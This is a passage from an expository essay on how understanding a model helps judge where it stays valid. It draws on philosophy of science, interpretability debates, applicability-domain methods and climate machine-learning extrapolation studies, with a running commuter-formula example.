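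ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters, but not a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. Researchers worked out what several of the larger network's neurons do and could even use the idea to build a more accurate network by hand. But they couldn't turn their findings into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Testing the network on random inputs would measure its accuracy more efficiently. ARC still aims to exploit all of a network's structure, unlike *A Pragmatic Vision*, but both judge explanations by how well they predict.

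*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) suggests training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, while making it pass the information through a short list of concepts that people can read. If this works, much of the understanding would belong to the assistant, or to the person and the assistant together, as Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would say. The null results of Karvonen and colleagues are a reason for caution, because two of their tools were also AI systems trained to interpret activations, though they did not test this design.

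Other critics worry about how practical tests affect research. A reader's reply collected with *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another reader responds that most progress comes from modest improvements. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that interpretability methods take more effort than the black-box methods they have to compete with, and that the research that survives is whatever outperforms those methods, whether or not it has improved anyone's understanding.

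This worry is justified if the test is too narrow. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, relevance patching looks only slightly useful if we consider just the predicted decisions, but it was much better at finding the facts on which the decisions depended. Someone who knows those facts can answer what-if questions that the test didn't include. But giving up on prediction would make it hard to tell a correct interpretation from one that merely sounds convincing.

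*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more demanding use of prediction, in which an interpretation helps researchers find failures that existing tests have missed. It discusses gender in machine translation, where a network might rely on a person's profession as a stand-in for gender or might represent gender directly. Researchers can reproduce the evidence for both interpretations, but the two predict different behaviour on unfamiliar sentences. Testing the network on those sentences would show which interpretation developers should use when they try to correct the network.

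## Why would understanding a model help in judging where it is valid?

Someone who can predict a model's outputs still has to decide which of them to rely on. The driver can predict that the formula will give 121 minutes for a 60 km trip, but the real trip takes 75 minutes. Even so, Jebeile and colleagues think that understanding a model is connected to knowing its domain of validity. They call the ability to identify that domain "a genuine token of understanding".

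The question is pressing for climate models. Scientists can't yet compare a projection for 2080 with observations from that year, so they need some other reason to think that a model will still work in a warmer climate.

### Five criteria

Jebeile and colleagues use five criteria to judge how much understanding people can gain with a model. The table applies them to the driver's formula.

| Criterion | Question | The driver's formula |
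|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Can the user anticipate the model's qualitative behaviour? | Yes, completely |
| Representational accuracy | How well does the model capture the processes at work in the target? | Poorly, since it includes a rush hour but no school and no motorway |
| Empirical accuracy | How well do the outputs match the available observations? | Well, for most trips in the log |
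| Physical consistency | Do the outputs fit background knowledge, such as the laws of physics? | Yes, since a longer trip along the road always takes longer |
| Delimiting the domain of validity | Can the user say where the model applies? | Not until the driver learns about the school and the motorway |

They adapt de Regt and Dieks's concept of intelligibility to climate models, whose behaviour scientists can learn to anticipate only by running them with different settings. They measure intelligibility by how many what-if questions the user can answer after running the model in this way.

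The other criteria concern how the model relates to its target. Scientists can judge representational accuracy from the equations before running the program, but they need outputs to judge empirical accuracy. Physical consistency matters most where observations are missing. If energy appears from nowhere in a projection, scientists can tell that something is wrong with the model without waiting to observe the future climate.

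A model can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, an equation from physics may describe the processes better than a statistical correlation but fit the observations worse. Jebeile and colleagues examine two climate cases, one using conventional statistics and the other neural networks. In both, the statistical methods improved empirical accuracy but did somewhat worse on the other four criteria. The researchers conclude that neural networks reduce understanding in some respects, as older statistical methods already did, but don't eliminate it.

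### From handling a model to finding its limits

Every model is partial and idealised, so none is reliable in all circumstances. A user who doesn't know the idealisations may apply the model where they fail, and the program will still run. By manipulating the model, the user can find behaviour that looks wrong, which helps show where the model stops being reliable.

Manipulation can do this, as an example with invented numbers shows. The driver replaces the formula with a small neural network trained on the same log and feeds in one distance after another. For a midday trip, the network predicts 29 minutes at 14 km and 22 minutes at 14.5 km. There is only one road, so the car must pass the 14 km mark to reach 14.5 km. The longer trip can't typically be quicker, so the driver has found a fault in the network without making a trip.

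The driver can even calculate how large the fault must be. Suppose both predictions are within ε minutes of the typical times. Then the trip of 14 km takes at least 29 − ε minutes, and the trip of 14.5 km takes at most 22 + ε. Since the shorter trip can't take longer,

29 − ε ≤ 22 + ε, and therefore ε ≥ 3.5.

At least one of the predictions is wrong by 3.5 minutes or more, though the driver can't tell which. The two numbers came from manipulating the model, and background knowledge about roads showed that they can't both be right. This fits the view of Jebeile and colleagues that the criteria depend on one another.

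They also insist that a model with a narrow domain can still give understanding, as long as the user can say where its limits are. A driver who knows that the formula works up to 24 km, except near the school, can use it there and find another method for other trips. Another driver might have a formula that works for more trips but fails at a few unknown places, and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. But this criterion may be too generous, because someone can read on a thermometer's packaging that it works between −10 and 50 °C and learn nothing about how it responds to heat. Knowing a model's limits is valuable whatever the source, but it seems to be a sign of understanding only if the person could have worked some of them out.

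Jebeile and colleagues rate neural networks low on intelligibility, mainly because of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in ways that mislead a network. Researchers don't fully understand why such small changes have this effect, so they can't safely infer a network's behaviour on one input from its behaviour on a similar one. The developers of the climate model with neural networks also didn't try to learn about the networks by manipulating them. Jebeile and colleagues suspect that there were too many possible inputs and parameters to search systematically, and that a few trials would have revealed little. Developers routinely adjust networks, but usually to improve their performance rather than to find out how they behave in different circumstances.

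The point about developers' habits concerns how people worked with networks at the time, not a permanent feature of networks. Many researchers have since manipulated networks specifically to understand them. The problem of neighbouring inputs is more fundamental. If a prediction can drop by seven minutes within half a kilometre, good results at 13 and 15 km are weak evidence that the model is accurate at 14.5 km.

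### Range of invariance

Woodward's theory of explanation contains a similar idea about limits. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000), a relation between two quantities is invariant if it describes how the second changes with the first and continues to hold when someone intervenes on the first. The interventions under which it holds form its range of invariance. A relation can be invariant within some domain and have exceptions outside it, so invariance comes in degrees.

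Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of a plant whose height Y depends on the amounts of water X₁ and fertiliser X₂ that it receives:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where U stands for unknown sources of error. If a gardener changes the water and fertiliser a little and the height changes as the equation predicts, the equation explains something about the plant. But its range is narrow, and it is limited by more than the amount of water. The equation fails if the gardener pours out the whole season's water on the last day, or delivers it with a hose so powerful that it damages the plant. A statement of where a relation holds may therefore have to specify how a change comes about as well as how large it is.

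Relations with a wider range can show where narrower ones fail. Galileo's law says that an object dropped from a height of h metres falls for t seconds, where

h = 4.9t².

According to Galileo's law, a stone dropped from 100 m lands after about 4.5 seconds, if we ignore the air. On Mars it would take about 7.3 seconds. Galileo's law treats the Earth's mass and radius as fixed, whereas Newton's laws include them as variables and so still hold on other planets. Hitchcock and Woodward regard this as perhaps the most fundamental way one explanation can be deeper than another. It also helps us judge where Galileo's law is valid, because someone who knows Newton's laws can calculate how wrong Galileo's law would be on a planet that nobody has visited.

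A deeper relation isn't always more accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward observe that in biology and the social sciences, simple generalisations drawn directly from data are often more accurate within their own domains than deeper theories. Jebeile and colleagues find a similar trade-off in climate models.

A model can be right at scattered points and wrong between them. Hitchcock and Woodward add a term to Galileo's law that is zero at a few chosen heights and large in between. The altered law is right at those heights, but they deny that it explains anything. They suggest that an explanatory relation should hold for all values in some neighbourhood of the actual ones. A test set also consists of scattered points, so a good score doesn't by itself show that a network would be right between them.

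### Valid for what purpose?

Woodward's range concerns whether a relation holds, but a user often needs to know whether it holds well enough for their purpose. Newton's laws are slightly wrong at every speed, but the error is too small to matter when planning a car journey. Parker holds that people should judge a model by its adequacy for a purpose, and Jebeile and colleagues adopt this view.

Whether the strange behaviour of the driver's network marks a limit of its validity depends on what the driver needs the predictions for. One of the network's two predictions is wrong by at least 3.5 minutes. If the driver has a train to catch and can accept an error of only one minute, at least one of the two trips must lie outside the domain of validity. If the driver only wants to tell the family when to expect the car and can accept an error of five minutes, both trips may still lie inside it.

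Whether a model is adequate for a purpose also depends on who uses it and in what circumstances. A storm surge model that takes three days to run is useless for a warning 48 hours ahead, however accurate it is. A model may be adequate for forecasting even if the forecasters understand little of it, and before anyone knows that it is adequate. Jebeile and colleagues accept that understanding is not the primary purpose of many climate models, but argue that it helps people find out whether a model is adequate.

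### Is opacity the real obstacle?

Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, describes a common worry that scientists who don't understand a neural network may not be able to use it to understand the phenomenon it models. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, answers that the main obstacle is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to that phenomenon.

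Her starting point is Schelling's checkerboard. We learn the same thing about segregation whether somebody runs the model in one programming language or another, or moves coins around by hand. For years, though, there was no evidence that mild preferences about neighbours drive people's moves, so the model showed only how segregation could arise. Later research on real residents supplied some limited evidence, which improved what people could learn from the model but revealed nothing new about how it works.

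Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

| What the network does | Evidence connecting it with the target | What people can learn with it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs | Strong, since doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer | Why a particular mole needs a biopsy |
| Predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records (the "deep patient" model) | Partial, since gaps remain in what is known about the diseases | That such predictions are possible, and which correlations deserve study |
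| Guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites | Weak, since the network relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for such pictures | Nothing about the origins of sexual orientation |

Given five dating-profile photographs each of two men, one gay and one straight, the network correctly identified which was which 91% of the time, and 83% of the time for women. Its developers hoped that this accuracy would support a theory about prenatal hormones, but accuracy based on hairstyles would not be evidence for it.

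The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because all three networks are equally opaque. Similarly, giving three plants the same amount of water and different amounts of fertiliser might show that fertiliser helps, but it couldn't show whether water does.

The melanoma network is a better example for Sullivan on the question of validity. Its developers trained it mainly on pictures of white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin tones. Sullivan thinks this narrows the understanding people gain without taking it away, as Jebeile and colleagues say of narrow domains. But anyone who looked through the training pictures could suspect this limit without knowing anything about the network's internal workings.

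Sullivan accepts that people need some knowledge of the model. If all we knew about the checkerboard program was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, we could hardly use it to explain anything. She thinks developers of neural networks know enough, because they know how they trained the network and can examine it with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Such a map can show, for example, that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

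In that example, the model and the link are hard to separate. The finding about the snow is both a fact about how the network works and a reason to doubt that the network has learned anything about wolves. The drop in the driver's network between 14 and 14.5 km is similar. Jebeile and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they replied to Sullivan that an unstable output may be an artefact of the model.

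Other critics object to Sullivan's comparison of a network with a routine that calculates factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A climate scientist can safely ignore how that routine works because the scientist knows exactly what it should return for every number. Nobody has a similar description of what an image classifier should return for every possible picture. Ignorance of a model's workings is harmless when people can specify the right answers without the model, but that is also when they least need help judging where it is valid.

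### Two kinds of link, or a missing mechanism

Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, think "link uncertainty" is ambiguous. It can mean that a model lacks an empirical connection with its target, or that the model and its data fail to represent the target people have in mind. They also argue, against the spirit of Sullivan's view, that analysing a network's hidden layers can improve understanding of the phenomenon being modelled.

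In her reply, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan largely welcomes the distinction and gives her own example. Medical researchers trained a network to estimate the risk of death for patients with pneumonia. It was very accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did die less often, because hospitals were already treating them differently. The connection the network found was therefore real, but it couldn't be used to decide who needed treatment.

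The example shows how a model's adequacy for a purpose depends on its range of invariance. The connection between asthma and low risk holds as long as hospitals keep treating these patients as before. It would break if doctors relied on it to give these patients less care. The network was therefore adequate for predicting deaths under existing treatment but not for planning treatment, even for the same patients in the same hospital.

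Manipulation could have exposed the problem. A doctor who switched "asthma" on in a patient's data would have seen the estimated risk fall when it should have risen. But the doctor would recognise this as a problem only from already knowing about asthma, and someone without that knowledge might take it for a discovery.

The two sides also disagree about what people understand with such models. Shech and Tamir suggest that people understand the relationships between features in the data, and that it is inappropriate to expect causal explanations as well. Sullivan replies that scientists use these relationships to understand the world. In her view, the network suggests a possible explanation, which further research must support. She also rejects any general list of details that matter, since relevance depends on what one wants to understand. For example, the programming language is irrelevant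 to the causes of a disease, but it matters when asking whether the software will fail in a hospital.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, criticises the comparison with Schelling's model. In Jensen's view, machine learning models are grounded in observations from the start, but people don't know which causal mechanisms in the target produce the dependencies the network has found. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty and proposes to treat such networks as phenomenological models, which have an empirical basis but leave the underlying mechanism open. On this view, the networks also explain less than Sullivan suggests.

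The equation for the plant's height relates height to water without explaining how plants grow, so the gardener can't tell from it when more water will stop helping. The deep patient model may have the same weakness. It had unexpected trouble predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that because doctors screen for diabetes in routine check-ups, having had the tests revealed little about who would become ill. Sullivan infers that the model relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. If so, its predictions might get worse in a country where doctors order tests for other reasons.

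Jensen's term seems more useful than Sullivan's for judging validity, because a guess about the mechanism suggests where a model will fail, which a general lack of evidence doesn't. But the mechanism lies in the patients and their doctors rather than in the network, so studying the network could at most suggest which dependency to investigate.

### What a good record can establish

Durán and Formanek defend computational reliabilism, the view that people can trust a computational method without understanding how it works. Vandenburgh (2023) writes in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that this view draws on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is highly likely to produce true beliefs. Evidence that a method is reliable can include a history of successful use, robustness and the support of experts in the field. Good test scores may not be enough,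 because models often do worse in use than on carefully prepared data.

To see what a record can establish about new conditions, divide the cases a model meets into kinds. If a share pₖ of the cases are of kind k, and the model gets a fraction eₖ of them wrong, its overall error rate is

E = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ.

If only the mix of cases changes, and the record of a model's past errors gives the rate for each kind of case, anyone who knows the new mix can calculate the new overall error rate. The record helps little with kinds that were rare, and not at all with kinds that never occurred, unless people have reason to think these resemble the familiar ones.

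Vandenburgh imagines a program that detects Covid-19 in X-rays but mistakes SARS for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program makes no other errors. In one hospital, 100 of every 1,000 patients have Covid and one has SARS. The program diagnoses Covid 101 times and is wrong once, so its overall error rate is 0.1%. In a second hospital, 100 of every 1,000 patients have Covid and 200 have SARS. There, 200 of its 300 Covid diagnoses are wrong, and its overall error rate is 20%, which hardly anyone would have expected from the single error in the first hospital.

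A reliabilist can correctly answer that reliability always depends on the context, and nobody had shown the program to be reliable in the second hospital. But the two hospitals also differ in ways that don't matter, such as their addresses and the colour of their walls. Somebody has to know, or at least suspect, which things the program confuses in order to recognise that the number of SARS patients is the difference that matters. Reliabilists can learn this from experts or robustness tests, but then they rely on some understanding of the model or the target.

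Vandenburgh therefore asks for more than reliability. A user should be able to know that an output is correct, which requires that it could not easily have been wrong. Another Covid detector failed by this standard. Its developers had taken X-rays of patients with and without Covid from different collections, and the network had learned to use irrelevant differences between them, such as the space above the patient's shoulders. Researchers used interpretability methods to find which parts of the images affected the network's output. They then combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, and the network did worse on these new images. Testing on more X-rays from the same two collections would not have revealed the problem.

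Vandenburgh requires a model to withstand only the changes that are likely where people use it. A hospital that keeps strangers away from its scanner, for example, may not need to worry about deliberately altered X-rays.

Looking inside a model can raise false alarms too. Vandenburgh describes a program that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. A second input, y, is also 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with the question. The program calculates

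z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if z is greater than 0.5. An inspector would find that it uses the irrelevant y. Yet it is always right, because z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1.

The program in the example can fail if y takes other values. When x is 1 and y is −2, z is only 0.4 and the program wrongly reports 0. Somebody who had only seen the program answer correctly on all four original inputs would have no reason to expect this, but somebody who knows the formula can calculate that it fails whenever x is 1 and y is below about −1.67. They would still have to find out whether such values of y ever occur.

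*Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models* argues that in scientific uses of machine learning, many incompatible mechanisms in the system being studied produce essentially the same relationships within the range of the data. Outside that range, these mechanisms may imply very different things.

### Which steps of the argument hold

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that models of the world have limits, or that users who don't know a model's idealisations may misapply it. It doesn't follow that users have to understand how the model works, since they can learn about some limits from the training data, a manual or other people's experience. The step from manipulating a model to finding its limits is the weakest. Manipulation shows where the model's behaviour changes, but the domain of validity also depends on where the target's behaviour changes. The driver's road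 provides an example of each combination:

| | The road changes | The road stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The predictions change abruptly** | The rush hour begins, and the formula adds five minutes (valid on most trips) | The network's prediction drops between 14 and 14.5 km (an artefact) |
| **The predictions continue as before** | The motorway begins, and the formula still adds two minutes per kilometre (not valid) | The trip lengthens from 20 to 24 km (valid) |

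The driver can change the inputs to find out whether the predictions change abruptly, but this does not show whether the road itself changes abruptly. Sometimes one piece of background knowledge is enough to expose an artefact, as with the network. The motorway is harder to discover because the formula behaves the same way at 60 km as at 6 km, and a journey of 121 minutes is possible.

Manipulating the formula still helps here, because it shows the driver what to check about the road. The driver can learn by trying a few distances that the formula adds two minutes for every kilometre, which is equivalent to a constant speed of 30 km/h. The driver can then look at a map for places where cars go faster or slower than that, and will find a motorway and perhaps a school.

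## How is the edge of a model's valid domain found in practice?

Someone who uses a model to predict the strength of a new alloy, or summer temperatures in 2080, usually has only the training data and the model itself to work out where the model stops being valid. Many researchers therefore measure how far a new input lies from the training data. Others train a model without any examples of one kind of condition, then test it on that condition. Climate and weather researchers have also changed physical conditions one at a time to see which changes make a model fail.

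### Measuring the distance from the training data

Chemists and materials scientists call the range of inputs for which a model's predictions are reliable its applicability domain. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, estimate it with a method called kernel density estimation. They place a small hump over each training example and add the humps up. The total height K(x) is large where many training examples lie close together, and zero where there are none nearby. The dissimilarity of a new input x is

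d(x) = 1 − K(x) / K_max,

where K_max is the greatest total height at any training example. So d is 0 in the most densely covered place and 1 beyond the reach of every hump. If the inputs have several features, the researchers first rescale them to the same spread, so that no feature dominates because of its units.

Suppose the driver's log contains six trips, of 2, 8, 9, 10, 14 and 20 km, and the driver measures dissimilarity by distance alone. Each hump reaches 3 km to either side, and its height s km from the centre is 1 − (s/3)². At 9 km, the humps centred on 8, 9 and 10 km add up to 0.89 + 1 + 0.89 = 2.78, the highest total at any distance. At 15 km, only the hump centred on 14 km contributes, so d = 1 − 0.89/2.78 = 0.68.

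| Trip | Dissimilarity d | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 9 km, rush hour (the school) | 0 | 11 minutes |
| 15 km, rush hour | 0.68 | 2 minutes |
| 24 km, midday | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 60 km, midday | 1 | 46 minutes |

This road is an unusually bad case for the method, but it shows two ways the method can fail. The calculation uses only the inputs, so the queue at the school has no effect on d. Once a trip is beyond the last hump, d is 1 whether the trip is slightly too long or three times too long.

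The user still needs a cut-off, a value of d above which to reject predictions. To find one, Schultz and colleagues repeatedly leave out part of the data, including whole clusters of similar materials, and train the model on the rest. They count a left-out example as inside the domain if the model's error on it is smaller than the typical error of always guessing the average. Then they try different cut-offs and choose the one with the highest value of

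F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The precision P is the share of accepted examples that are inside the domain, and the recall R is the share of inside examples that the cut-off accepts. For one model of steel strength, researchers sorted the left-out examples into groups with similar d and compared each group's average error. The best cut-off was 0.85. All three groups above it had larger errors than guessing the average, and all the groups below it had smaller ones. A user of this model would accept a prediction for an alloy with a d of 0.8 and reject one with a d of 0.95.

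In 16 of 20 combinations of data and model, a cut-off separated the good groups from the bad ones perfectly. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because of how they formed the groups and because they chose the cut-off to fit them. The results for single predictions were weaker. For one model of superconductors, the best cut-off accepted nearly every left-out example, although for 38% of them the model did no better than guessing the average. In a test of whether materials belonged to a familiar chemical family, a cut-off strict enough for 95% precision (0.45) rejected four-fifths of the materials that did belong.

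Like the domain of validity, the best cut-off depends on the purpose. When the researchers reduced the acceptable error on an artificial dataset by three quarters, the best cut-off fell from 1.00 to 0.74.

Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, stress that all such measures are related to accuracy only on average, so a prediction with a low score may be less accurate than another with a high one. Their interest was practical, since the drug company GSK uses sensor readings to predict how much vaccine a batch will yield, and raw materials and equipment change over time. They consider measures more powerful if they use the model as well as the inputs, for example by training several versions of the model and checking how much their predictions differ. Huang and colleagues make further use of the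 model by predicting errors from a network's internal features.

The shape of the domain also matters. A simple check accepts an input if each of its values lies between the smallest and largest in the training data, but this allows combinations that never occur, such as air that is both very cold and very moist. *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (2022) tested a learned program that corrected a climate model as it ran, with a detector that switched the correction off wherever a column of air differed too much from the training data. Without a detector, one version of the corrected model crashed. The simple check prevented the crash but otherwise gave far worse results than the other versions. The best results came from a detector that had learned the shape of the training data, with its cut-off at the lowest score of any training example, though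 it switched the correction off in a large fraction of the columns.

### Withholding a whole kind of condition

In 1986, the hydrologist Vít Klemeš proposed testing models that calculate a river's flow from rainfall and other weather under conditions unlike those they were fitted to. In his differential split-sample test, someone who wants to use a model in a drier climate fits it to the wet years in the historical record and tests it on the dry ones. Hydrologists commonly fitted a model to one part of the record and tested it on another, which is only an in-distribution test if both parts contain a similar mix of wet and dry years.

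Unlike a distance measure, this test compares the model's predictions with what the river did. The driver could do something similar by fitting the formula to trips of up to 12 km and testing it on trips of 12 to 20 km. The formula would do well, which is some evidence that it will also work at 24 km. But no trip in the log reaches the motorway, so the test can't reveal the failure at 60 km. Climate records impose a similar limit. *A critical view on the suitability of machine learning techniques to downscale* (Hernanz, García-Valero and colleagues, 2022) notes that climate researchers sometimes keep the warmest or driest years for testing, but that the gap between those years and the training years is usually smaller than the change they expect in the future.

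The test also examines a model trained on less data than the one people will use. It shows how well that type of model copes with a gap, but the finished model may do better or worse. The withheld years may also differ from the others in more than one way. If the dry years were also hot, researchers can't tell whether drought or heat caused a failure. Simulations remove some of these limits, because researchers can create a climate that has never occurred and change only one thing about it.

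### Clouds on an ocean-covered planet

Clouds can be a few hundred metres across, but the grid cells of a typical climate model are 50 to 100 km wide, so modellers usually write approximate rules for how much the clouds in a cell heat and moisten the air at each height. Running a small cloud simulation inside every cell is more realistic but takes much more computing. Gentine, Pritchard and colleagues (2018), in *Could Machine Learning Break the Convection Parameterization Deadlock?*, trained a neural network to replace these small simulations.

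The researchers used a simulated planet covered entirely by ocean, with fixed sea temperatures that varied only with latitude. Each of its 8,192 grid cells contained a cloud simulation. The network received the temperature and humidity at 30 heights, the incoming sunlight and a few other quantities, and predicted the heating and moistening at each height. They trained it on about 140 million examples from the first simulated year and tested it on the second. The network mostly put the heating and moistening in the right places, though its predictions were too smooth and were less accurate near the surface.

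The second year had the same sea temperatures as the first, so this was an in-distribution test. The network's predictions also had no effect on the simulated weather, so its errors couldn't build up. In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) connected a similar network to the rest of the climate model, so the network's outputs changed the temperatures and humidity it received at the next step. The combined model ran stably for years and closely reproduced the average climate and the extremes of rainfall.

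They then added areas of warmer and cooler water around the tropics, up to 3 °C from the original temperatures. The network shifted the heating to roughly the right places, and the average temperatures in the lower atmosphere were within 1 °C of the correct ones. Next they warmed the whole ocean in steps of 1 °C, up to 4 °C. The network failed in the much warmer climates. At 4 °C, the band of strong heating near the equator became blurred, and unrealistic patterns developed in the air near the surface.

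O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, tested a larger warming of 6.5 °C on another simulated planet without land. Their program, a random forest, averaged the predictions of many decision trees. It imitated a conventional set of rules for convection (the rising of warm, moist air) rather than detailed cloud simulations. Both groups also trained their programs on the warm climate and used them in the cooler one.

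| Program | Trained on | Used in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Rasp and colleagues | Cooler climate | 4 °C warmer | Fails, with large temperature errors |
| | Warmer climate | Cooler | Realistic at the equator, fails at the poles |
| | Both | Both, and the steps between | Works |
| Forest of O'Gorman and Dwyer | Cooler climate | 6.5 °C warmer | No skill within about 25° of the equator |
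| | Warmer climate | Cooler | Works, except near the poles, where convection is weak |
| | Both | Both | Works |

O'Gorman and Dwyer explain why cooling did so much less harm to the forest than warming. A place in the cooler climate usually has a counterpart further from the equator in the warm climate, with a similar surface temperature and a similar depth of the weather-producing layer of air. The warm climate's middle latitudes therefore provide training examples that resemble the cooler climate's tropics. But nowhere in the cooler climate is as hot as the warm climate's tropics, so a forest trained on the cooler climate has no examples of those conditions.

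They tested the explanation by training another forest only on the parts of the warm climate more than 25° from the equator. As expected, it failed in the warm tropics but still predicted convection in the cooler tropics well. They also used the explanation to estimate where the forest trained on the cooler climate should start to fail, which is the latitude where the warm climate is, on average, as hot as the cooler climate's hottest latitude. The estimate was 19° from temperatures near the surface and 24° from temperatures higher up, which is close to the observed limit of about 25°.

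A distance measure could also have identified the warm tropics as unfamiliar. It could not have shown how much damage the errors would do once the forest was running in a climate model, where they spread from the tropics to other latitudes, or that the forest's errors near the poles would matter so little. The polar errors were worse for the network, perhaps because, unlike the forest, it also had to predict heating by sunlight and infrared radiation. The forest's predictions are also averages of training examples, so they can't differ much from them, whereas a network's outputs have no such limit.

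### Inputs that stay familiar in a warmer climate

Developers who know which change makes a network fail may be able to represent its inputs in a way that prevents the failure. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) did this in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* for the networks that replace cloud simulations. They note that the earlier network still worked in climates 1 to 2 °C warmer than its training climate but made large errors when the climate was 4 °C warmer.

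One difficulty is humidity. Such networks usually receive the specific humidity q, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Warm air can hold more vapour, roughly 7% more for each degree, so a warmer climate produces values of q that the network never received in training. Beucler and colleagues replaced it with the relative humidity

q / q_s,

where q_s is the most vapour the air can hold at its temperature. For example, air that contains 15 g of vapour and can hold 20 g has a relative humidity of 75%. After a warming of 4 °C it can hold about 26 g, and if it then contains 19.5 g, its relative humidity is still 75%.

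They replaced temperature with a measure of buoyancy, which shows whether air rising from near the surface would be lighter than the air around it. They also divided the heat that evaporation carries away from the sea by the dryness of the air just above the water, so the result depends mainly on the wind. The table shows the networks' average squared errors on ocean planets with seas 4 °C colder and 4 °C warmer than in a climate like today's.

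| Training climate | Inputs | Error in the cold climate | Error in the warm climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Usual | 172 | 2,167 |
| Cold | Replaced | 169 | 422 |
| Warm | Usual | 386 | 362 |
| Warm | Replaced | 199 | 355 |

With the usual inputs, a network trained on the cold climate had six times the error in the warm climate of one trained there. In the cold climate, the network trained on the warm climate had only about twice the error of the one trained there, which is the same asymmetry that O'Gorman and Dwyer found. Replacing the inputs almost removed both gaps. This advantage was not visible in the usual scores, which were nearly the same (172 and 169). Those scores would also have made a simple linear regression look like a poor choice, because its error was 288 in the cold climate where it was trained. But its error in the warm climate was 759, far below the 2,167 of the network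 with the usual inputs.

The researchers replaced the inputs one after another, which showed how much each contributed to the failure. Changing only the humidity reduced the error in the warm tropics by a factor of five to ten, and the other two changes mostly reduced it further. But the order mattered, because replacing temperature alone seemed to make the network worse, and the researchers saw the benefit only when they replaced humidity as well. Testing each change separately would have led to the wrong conclusion about temperature, just as patching one part of a network at a time can hide how two parts interact.

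These results also show a weakness of distance measures, because an input's distance from the training data depends on which variables the developers use to describe it. The same column of warm, moist air is far from the training data in specific humidity but close to it in relative humidity. Comparing the two climates can show that specific humidity has shifted, but the developers need some physics to know that relative humidity is a good replacement.

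The replacement inputs helped less when networks trained on the ocean planet were tested on one with continents. They reduced the error from 1,098 to 297 in the cold climate, but only from 1,354 to 1,241 in the warm one. When networks trained on the cold planet with continents were tested on the cold ocean planet, the replacements raised the error from 247 to 312. So inputs that make a network robust to warming may not make it robust to a different geography. Like Gentine and colleagues, Beucler and colleagues tested the networks separately from the climate model, so the tests could not reveal errors that build up while the climate model runs.

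### Local climate and the stationarity assumption

A global climate model calculates averages over large areas, which are of limited use to someone planning a reservoir in a mountain valley. Downscaling estimates local conditions from such averages. In statistical downscaling, researchers use past observations to find a relation

y = f(x),

where x describes the large-scale weather and y is, for example, the highest temperature of the day in the valley. To apply it to the future, they have to assume that the relation will stay the same as the climate changes. This is the stationarity assumption.

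A projection can fail because x moves outside the range of the training data, or because f itself changes. For instance, f may change as the soil dries out, so that the same weather pattern produces a hotter afternoon. Similarly, if the council lowers the speed limit on the driver's road, a 15 km trip will take longer, even though trips of that length are as familiar as before. A measure of distance from the training data can detect unfamiliar values of x but not a change in f.

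The review *Machine Learning in Climate Downscaling* (2026) uses the term "performance paradox" for models that do very well on historical data but fail when the climate changes. Benestad (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Downscaling Global Climate Model Future Projections*, compares the problem to training a model on winter rainfall and using it in summer. He objects to studies that test machine learning methods only on present weather. He expects methods with many adjustable parameters to win such comparisons, but he says this is no evidence that they will be reliable in a future climate.

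Hernanz and colleagues showed how misleading an ordinary test can be. They predicted daily maximum temperatures at 16,156 points in Spain from the temperature of the air about 1.5 km up. When they split the days randomly into training and test sets, linear regression, support vector regression and two neural networks all had typical errors of about 2.5 °C. They then trained the same methods on the 60% of days when the air above was coolest and tested them on the rest. Linear regression's error rose to 3.3 °C, and the other methods' errors rose to between 5.5 and 7.7 °C.

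In a milder test, the researchers shifted the inputs by one standard deviation, so that at most 13% of the days were outside the training range. One network's errors rose by up to 19%, and the other's by up to 63%. The networks had different activation functions, which had made almost no difference in the ordinary test. However, the researchers had no real temperatures for the shifted days, so they used the linear regression's predictions as the right answers, which favours methods that extrapolate in a straight line.

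Researchers can test larger changes by treating a detailed physical model of a region as if it were reality. They train the downscaling method on the model's simulated past and test it on the simulated future. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the method, because the physical model's simulation of the future may also be wrong.

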